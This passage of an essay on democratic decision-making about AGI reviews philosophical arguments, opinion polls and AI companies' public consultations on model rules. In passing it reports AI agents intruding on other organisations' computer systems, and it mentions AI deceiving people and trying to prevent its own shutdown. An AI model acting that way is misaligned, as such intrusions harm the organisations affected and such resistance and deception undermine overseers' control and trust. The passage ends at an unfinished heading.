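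Himmelreich's objections therefore count against adding consultations and assemblies, but not against a parliament debating AGI and then permitting or forbidding it. Lazar and Pascal allow the public to decide through representatives, so someone could accept all of Himmelreich's objections and still support their central demand. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight sceptical arguments are misconceptions, while accepting that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's point about resources, at least, is a sound reason to pay participants and to choose the form of participation carefully.

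### Majorities and minorities

A liberal might object even to a decision by parliament, because a majority that controls what other people build or use can force its own way of life on them. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley distinguishes two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs a say in how they are governed, without letting any group impose its ethics or religion on the rest. "Homogenizing" democracy means finding the values of the good majority and pushing everyone else to conform to them.

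Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and the town puts the purchase to a vote. With 1,000 voters, the mosque needs 501 votes. Even if all 100 Muslims and all 100 people in neither group supported it, 301 of the 800 Catholics would have to vote for what they regard as a false religion, so it would probably lose. That result would be unjust even though every vote counted equally, because the town should never have put the question to a vote.

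Masley sees the same mistake in some campaigns against AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use a chatbot daily. He thinks it obvious that if a quarter of the population likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, the half that hates it shouldn't be able to ban it. He also objects when opponents of data centres claim that nobody is asking for them, because this leaves people who want more AI out of the debate.

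Whether AGI is like the mosque depends on what happens to people who want nothing to do with it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether a company can coerce people through the values it builds into an AI. Suppose an AI assistant refuses on ethical grounds to buy meat. A user is still free if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, but not if using that assistant has become the only practical way to shop.

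People who dislike chatbots can mostly avoid them, just as a Catholic can walk past a mosque. But a translator can't avoid the effects of a machine that has ended the demand for translation, and nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. Building AGI therefore seems to impose a risk on other people, unlike using a chatbot, which looks like a private choice.

Masley largely accepts this. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. He would also let people demand forms of intervention he would normally reject, because AI could make powerful new weapons easy to obtain and concentrate wealth in a few companies. His objection is to some of the reasons for which a majority might act, and he would still let it protect itself from real dangers.

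That restriction is hard to enforce, because people who dislike something can exaggerate the harm it does. Masley thinks this has happened with data centres, and that they impose no more on their neighbours than other industries do. A majority that simply finds AI distasteful might likewise ban AGI in the name of safety. A legislature could publish its evidence and let courts review the ban, but a judge would struggle to separate fear from dislike while the dangers remain uncertain. Minorities also need protection from the opposite decision, since a vote to authorise AGI would impose its risks on everyone who voted against it.

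Masley is also wary of making AI models reflect majority opinion. He cites polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and he is glad that the leading chatbots don't share this view. He would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own models. That could work for chatbots, but a country either builds AGI or doesn't, so some people will have to live with a decision they oppose.

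### What lay people can judge

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If most citizens can't tell a sound safety test from a useless one, a vote on AGI might violate that right for everyone it affects.

*Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a neat story about AI can turn out to be wrong. Amodei was answering theorists who predict that AI will destroy humanity, not arguing against letting the public decide. But if people who have studied AI risk for years can't judge such questions, a citizen with a few weekends of briefings presumably can't either.

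Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups can be wiser than their members, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, but the theorem supports this only when each voter is more likely than not to be right. It concerns independent votes between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority among three voters is right about 65% of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98%. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority among 101 is right about 2% of the time. A larger electorate would therefore do worse on a technical question that misleads most people.

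Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters are almost never independent, since they read the same news and listen to the same campaigns. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions, but democrats would still have to show that those assumptions hold for decisions about AI. An expert panel could also use the theorem to defend its own majority votes.

A more promising reply is to divide the work between residents and experts. *The urban right to AI* proposes giving residents power over a system's objectives, its constraints and the risks they are willing to accept, but not its technical parameters. Experts would work within the limits residents set. The two roles aren't fully separate, because people can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept if they misunderstand the risk, and experts can influence that decision by how they describe the risk.

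Some philosophers would also let experts decide questions of value. Steingrüber and Baum cite a 2025 proposal by Riesen and Boespflug to base AI's values on moral expertise. But reasonable people, including moral philosophers, disagree deeply about what is right and even about whether there is a right answer. If nobody can show that a set of values is correct, the claim that it is correct can't justify imposing it on people who reject it.

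The experts could respond by estimating how likely each moral theory is to be true, weighing each option by how highly each theory rates it, and choosing the option with the highest total. Supporters of democratic decision-making have to explain why their voting rules are fair to people who reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach is enough on its own, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input. They discuss how an AI should behave, but the same disagreement about values affects the decision whether to build one.

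Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the knowledgeable, even if it worked well, would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. If a panel of experts, or an AI, handled the arrival of AGI perfectly, the public could be grateful but couldn't take credit for having chosen well. This is a real loss, but avoiding it is probably not worth a much higher chance of catastrophe.

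Deference is also risky when the experts have a financial interest in AGI, as developers do. Häggström sensibly replies that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him that the worst predictions will fail, he should set out his reasoning so that others can examine it. Citizens can notice when an expert declines to give an argument, even if they couldn't produce one themselves.

Lack of knowledge is a problem for legislatures as well as citizens' assemblies. Lin notes that lawmakers struggle to understand AI well enough to regulate it, because it changes so fast and they lack expertise. Both bodies can call on experts for help. If lay people should never decide technical matters, then parliaments should not decide whether to allow nuclear power either.

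### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, makes the most detailed case that delaying it would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is also dangerous.

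His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

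That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended lives by only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

Bostrom then considers delaying AGI while researchers make it safer. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. The longest delays are worthwhile when the initial danger is high and safety improves slowly but steadily, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. Including the better lives that people might lead after launch strengthens the case for launching early, but only modestly, because the extra years of life already dominate the calculation. In many of these cases, he prefers developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

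Bostrom's argument implies that any process that delays AGI could be extremely harmful, though he doesn't present it as an argument against public participation. At today's rate, about 186 million people would die during a three-year delay. The harm would be the same whether an assembly, a parliament or a cautious company caused the delay, so the objection isn't specific to letting the public decide.

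Deliberation also need not delay AGI, because citizens can discuss it while researchers continue to work on it. Lives are at stake only if a government makes developers stop until the public has decided, and the earlier the discussion begins, the shorter that stop would have to be. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures therefore has a reason to want public discussion to start soon. The pause he recommends before deployment would also give voters a late chance to refuse.

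In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. That choice matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but saw it as one element of a more plausible view.

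Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports Häggström, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient first.

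Averages also hide disagreements. Under Bostrom's formula, with a gain of 20 years, a young woman who expects to live another 60 years should refuse any risk above 25%, while an old man with ten years left could accept up to 67%. They might agree on every fact about the technology and still want opposite things, and no expert on AI could tell them whose interests should prevail.

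## What people say they want, before and after deliberating

Supporters and critics of a public decision on AGI both make assumptions about what people want and how well they would judge the issue. Opinion polls can test some of these assumptions, and they show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast but few treat it as a priority. Researchers know much less about what members of the public want after they study AI, and almost nothing about what they would conclude about AGI.

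### The wish to slow down

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The margin of error was about three percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly (76% compared with 54%).

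About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim as important, so their answers don't show what they would give up to keep AI under control. The answers do suggest that the public worries less than President Trump does about losing ground to China, his main reason for not slowing down.

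A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were optimistic about scientific advances. Overall, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

In the few months before both polls, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, as Hendrix recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), and Amodei called for slower development. But public support for slowing down predates these events. In August 2023, 72% of voters preferred slower development in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Public Citizen, which also wants stricter rules, includes that figure in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls. YouGov got a similar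 result in May 2026 for the *Economist*, which had no such campaign. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% thought the pace too fast.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July. Nearly all of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in the spring, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In Annenberg's summer survey, the figures were 68% and 8%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share expecting a positive impact went from 17% to 18%. These changes are all small and could be due to chance.

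People can want more regulation without being pessimistic about AI. In the spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still thought the government had done too little.

### From slowing down to prohibition

Hendrix compared five differently worded national polls from 2026. The share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range, so the wording, the dates and the choice of respondents probably matter too.

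One reason is that pollsters offer different answer choices. In March 2026, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", nine points more than Annenberg found at about the same time. Quinnipiac asked for a yes or a no, whereas Annenberg also offered "about the right amount", which 26% chose. Some of that 26% might have said no to Quinnipiac.

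A question's wording can also make one answer more attractive. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Few people would say they favour carelessness, so this result probably overstates how many would accept a real delay. But the question included the main argument for speed, and most voters still chose the careful approach.

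The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) faced criticism over earlier polls showing support for SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety rules on developers of large AI models. It then wrote new questions with an economist who opposed the bill. More than six in ten of the state's voters still supported it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, so a poll sponsor's wording can't explain all of the support for regulation, at least in California.

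Most of these polls ask about AI in general. The main exception is a survey of 2,000 American adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the results on 19 October, three days before its Statement on Superintelligence, so the institute had an interest in finding support for a ban.

The survey asked about two levels of advanced AI. "Expert-level" systems would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, a higher standard than matching the median human. "Superhuman" systems, a form of superintelligence, would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents read a description of each level, with a sentence on what supporters and critics believed, and rated reasons for and against building it. They then chose how developers should proceed.

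The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% of all respondents chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof of safety first. Some people therefore seem willing to allow something like AGI but not superintelligence.

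The institute also reported that only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure counted only people who wanted developers to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. Others said it should go through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Bryson Gillette counted both groups as supporting development under current conditions. Together they made up 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI, still a small minority but about three times the reported 5%.

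In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) that 58% were opposed, almost twice the share who had said "never" a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that many people who would accept superintelligence under strict conditions say they oppose it when nobody mentions conditions.

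| Poll | Reported by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March 2026 | Public Citizen | Does AI development need to slow down? | 66% agreed |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Balara | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others? | About 80% careful |
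| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Mousicos | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Bryson Gillette | How, if at all, should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 30% never, about 34% only once proven safe |

If nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe, as Mowshowitz suspects, the 34% who want proof first would get the same result as the 30% who want a permanent ban. Few respondents probably considered this before answering.

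Some answers to the 2025 survey are also hard to reconcile. Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Regulating AI like ordinary software was at least as popular as the pause, so at least 28% of respondents must have supported both of these, although a government could hardly do both at once. People who agree with most of the proposals put to them are expressing a general wish for control rather than choosing a policy.

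### Opinion outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is more limited, even though AGI would affect their citizens just as much. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults people about AI, questioned 1,103 participants in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, an average of about 16 per country. The organisers stress that it isn't a nationally representative poll.

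Even so, one of its results bears on Lazar and Pascal's fear that people would gradually hand government over to machines. Of the participants, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. This may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI, and people who think a machine would decide better may not want it to decide. But the result suggests that some people would be tempted to let it.

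In French-speaking Switzerland, EPFL and the University of Geneva combined a survey of 734 residents with a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. The assembly's 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The survey gives organisers a picture of wider opinion, and the assembly gives members time to work out what to do about it, which a poll alone does not. But the views of one wealthy region can't represent those of the billions of people American polls leave out.

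### Worry without priority

People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still care more about other things. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. As Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did.

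The headline is unfair to these voters, since someone who cares about AI might still rank it third, after the cost of living and health care. They may also think they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Two-thirds of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected developers to build superhuman AI, although most of them didn't want it under current conditions.

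Alternatively, many of the 27% may not fully believe what they told the pollster. Someone who thought that AI would probably kill her children would normally rank it above inflation. A poll can't distinguish resignation from a casual answer, but the difference matters for anyone claiming that a quarter of voters fear extinction.

AI has become more prominent. In *Deliberative Polling* (2019), a post proposing a public deliberation on AGI, qfrerichs noted that Americans had recently ranked AI lowest of 15 global risks for both likelihood and impact. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026 and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year.

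Concern seems to grow fastest when AI affects people directly. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while opinions about AI's overall impact hardly changed. People who answered both surveys showed a similar shift, so the increase wasn't just the result of questioning different people.

Jain expects opinion on AI to change quickly if its dangers become real. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters treat AI as a priority. A frightened public might then demand action before it has had time to deliberate, which is another reason to start discussing AGI earlier.

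For now, election results are weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. If only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, a party that wins an election can't plausibly claim a mandate for its AI policy. Voters also lack a clear choice, because 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and the rest were almost evenly divided between the parties or trusted both. But giving AI low priority doesn't mean consenting to whatever the government does about it. Most people never vote based on food safety either, and a government that abandoned it couldn't claim their approval.

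### What happens when people study the question

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. It compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. The control groups help show which changes in opinion came from deliberation, since outside events such as a frightening news story could also change the opinions of people who didn't deliberate.

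However, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the exercise concerned Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed how employers, hospitals and landlords use these systems, what rights consumers should have, and who should be liable for mistakes. The law doesn't cover generative AI such as ChatGPT, let alone AGI. Someone who has learned how landlords use software to screen tenants is better prepared to vote on tenant screening, but hasn't considered whether anyone should build a machine that outperforms every human.

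The sample is also small. A simple random sample of 202 people has a margin of error of about seven points, and one of 52 people has a margin of about 14, so the Colorado group could reliably show only large differences from the rest of the state.

Other deliberations are similarly narrow. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). Meta's second Community Forum was about chatbots, as described in *Navigating the Future of AI* from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

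The 2019 post proposed a deliberative poll on AGI itself, partly because a short introduction gives people too little time to think about the full range of possible outcomes. None of these deliberations were about AGI itself, so they can't show whether people who studied it would become more or less willing to permit it.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran the closest thing to an informed national poll on a wider range of dangers. It surveyed 1,202 adults online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Over about 20 minutes, respondents read a briefing, rated arguments for and against each proposal, and then gave their verdict.

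In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents rated five arguments for and five against a proposal to require AI systems to pass safety tests before anyone could use them for important decisions such as loans and medical coverage. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. Afterwards, 79% favoured the proposal. Respondents also wanted government audits of systems already in use (78%) and an international treaty banning weapons that choose to fire without a human decision (74%).

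These majorities held even though respondents had been given good opposing arguments, which an ordinary poll can't show. But respondents didn't discuss the proposals with anyone or question experts. The researchers also didn't ask for respondents' opinions before the briefing, so nobody knows whether it changed any minds. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear highly autonomous AI that people couldn't control, but none of the proposals was about whether to build it.

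### Competence and consent

Annenberg compared the same people's answers in its two surveys, taken a few months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. These views were about as consistent as people's reports of how often they had used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. This suggests that people weren't just making up their opinions on the spot, though those opinions could still be badly informed.

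Support for regulation does not seem to come mainly from ignorance. In the Maryland survey, 93% of people with postgraduate degrees favoured testing AI before use, compared with 75% of people with a high school education or less. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic than non-users, but 63% of the heavy users still thought the government had done too little.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is less reliable evidence of the same pattern. Among people who scored highly on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But some questions tested whether people knew that AI can already deceive people and try to prevent its own shutdown. People who had read about AI's dangers were likely to do well on these, so the quiz partly measured exposure to reasons for worry.

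People also distinguish between uses of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected it to be good for medical research, but only 12% for jobs. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that when Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about AI companies' visions of utopia, respondents didn't find them desirable. People can make these judgements about what AI should be for without knowing how to test a model.

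Other evidence is less encouraging. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. It also found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figure had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Many people may simply have responded to a Republican president who champions the industry, since learning more about AI probably wouldn't have moved the parties in opposite directions. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, but that agreement may not last if AI becomes more partisan.

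People who want more control over AI don't necessarily want to exercise it themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. These answers are closer to Himmelreich's preference for better administration than to support for a referendum. Voters are also divided over whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries, which matters because a national pause might only help foreign rivals. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that 51% wanted to coordinate and 49% wanted the United States to act independently.

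A legislature could reasonably cite this evidence to justify requiring developers to show that powerful systems are safe. The evidence offers much weaker support for a permanent ban, which fewer than a third of Americans chose even for superhuman AI. Developers have even less support for claiming that the public has authorised AGI, since only 17% wanted expert-level AI to go ahead under current conditions.

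## What company-run public consultations have changed

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how AI models should behave, and some have changed their rules in response. Developers could use such consultations as an alternative to a vote on AGI, building public values into AI as they develop it and adjusting it as opinions change.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world's people should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". Bounds are limits that no user can remove, and defaults are what a model does unless a user asks for something else. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a suitable process. They also wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them.

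They did not offer the public a choice about whether to build superintelligence. They argued that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like a global surveillance regime. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, but did not propose that the public set the limit.

### OpenAI's grants

Three days later, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of writing rules for AI. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report by 20 October, about three months after OpenAI planned to choose the winners. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO".

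OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour because it could test the answers by modifying a model. It acknowledged that people could also decide questions about AI's economic impact and who receives its benefits. The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company cared more about the methods than the answers. Judging the grants only by how many rules they changed would therefore be unfair.

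Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied to OpenAI's grant program for democratic input to AI. The ten winners tried methods such as video discussions, chatbot interviews and letting people spread voting tokens across several statements. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others.

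One team, Collective Dialogues, had American participants draft guidelines for chatbots on topics including vaccines. Every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in each session, the majority outvoted a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions.

### The Recursive Public pilot

The think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran one of the ten projects. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that the three organisations wanted the results of each public discussion to feed into the next. They recruited an international group of 528 people, an international youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212.

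Participants used Polis, a website where people read short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on, which ordinary polls don't allow. The software groups people who vote alike and finds statements that every group supports.

The international group began by proposing priorities for governing AI. Of its 389 statements, 307 received at least 70% agreement and 171 received at least 90%. Much of this agreement was on things few people would oppose. For example, participants voted 75 to 6 that legislation was needed to make the use of AI transparent. Most people voted on only some of the statements, so that result is based on about 80 votes from a group of 528.

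Agreement was much rarer when the youth group discussed whether AI should give different answers in different cultures. Only two of its 51 statements reached 70% agreement, and none reached 90%. Participants voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT varying its answers on women's rights by country, but 144 to 106 for AI tools to reflect local traditions in very religious countries. Someone writing rules for a chatbot would have to decide what to do when those traditions restrict women's rights.

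The international group's priorities went well beyond how chatbots behave. Many statements were about power, and participants worried that AI would concentrate power in companies or governments. Some people thinking about AGI proposed putting all AI development under a single company or state, but most voters rejected this idea. Most also rejected a global agency with authority over AI, but wanted a permanent international forum on AI regulation.

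The question about culture, by contrast, came almost word for word from OpenAI's list. Even without interference from OpenAI, a team with OpenAI funding and a three-month deadline had good reason to pick a question the company wanted answered.

The international group was also far from representative. About half its members came from Britain, half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men. Devine and colleagues defend this as a way to include the relevant viewpoints, as vTaiwan did when it brought taxi drivers and Uber drivers together. This approach works well for collecting arguments, but it doesn't reliably show how many people accept them.

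vTaiwan's discussions normally lead to a decision by Taiwan's parliament. This one ended with a report to OpenAI. About 40 people also met in person in Taiwan, where most agreed that AI companies should not determine whether a model's output is biased, but they disagreed about who should. Devine and colleagues recommended tying the next pilot to one specific company decision and giving participants some power over it. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models, without promising to share any decisions.

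### Training a model on the public's principles

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on public input in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). A roughly representative group of 1,094 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 35 per person.

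Polis found two groups of people who tended to vote differently. To keep the larger group from deciding everything, the researchers favoured statements with a high "group-aware consensus" score, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other that agrees. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. A statement that 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support has 89% support overall but scores only about 0.50. A statement that 80% of each group supports has less support overall but scores higher, at 0.64.

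The researchers then removed duplicates and rewrote the most widely supported statements as instructions for training. Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, has a model judge responses against written principles and trains on those judgements. A statement that AI should not be racist, for example, would become an instruction to choose the less racist of two responses. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, with more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

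Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social prejudice. These results are good evidence that a developer can use principles from ordinary people without making a worse chatbot, although the experiment compared only one pair of models.

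The effect on Anthropic's commercial products was small. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic itself chose which of the public's principles to adopt.

### Forums on chatbots and agents

Meta has asked people to deliberate before giving their views. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum, a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants were generally willing to let chatbots remember past conversations and behave in humanlike ways, as long as users knew about it. A later forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

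Meta treated the results as advice, and outsiders can't easily tell which of its features would have been different without the forums.

Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum brought in several companies at once, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its 503 American and Indian participants met in November 2025. They were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones, where they wanted safeguards such as asking the user for approval.

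If people want an agent to ask permission before every payment, a company that adopts this rule alone may lose customers to a more convenient rival. Unlike a single company's consultation, a joint forum could solve this problem by getting companies to adopt the rule together, but this forum didn't require any of them to adopt anything.

### Comparing OpenAI's rules with people's preferences

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in its Model Spec. In 2025 it tested these rules against the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four responses to each of five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with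 it about 80% of the time.

OpenAI cautions that this agreement may overstate public support for the Spec. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about what people prefer, so its rankings could match participants' partly because of that training rather than because of what is in the Spec.

OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes, some of which came from a researcher and others from an AI model. OpenAI's staff then decided which to adopt, without asking the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The company also said it was less likely to change the rules that have the highest authority.

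LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports OpenAI's decisions on three proposals. OpenAI made it clearer that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because someone could use such content to manipulate voters on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change for further research.

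OpenAI had a sensible reason to refuse the tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign had a million such conversations. But this is a fault of the survey's design, and OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again.

A later analysis of the same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it can be to turn public opinion into rules. It collected about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging responses, and some contradicted each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion ruled out religious commentary while another called for Islamic context.

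The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They then asked 982 people to rank new responses. When two responses had different scores under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as a tool for studying models and stressed that the criteria represented the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

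### Anthropic's interviews and poll

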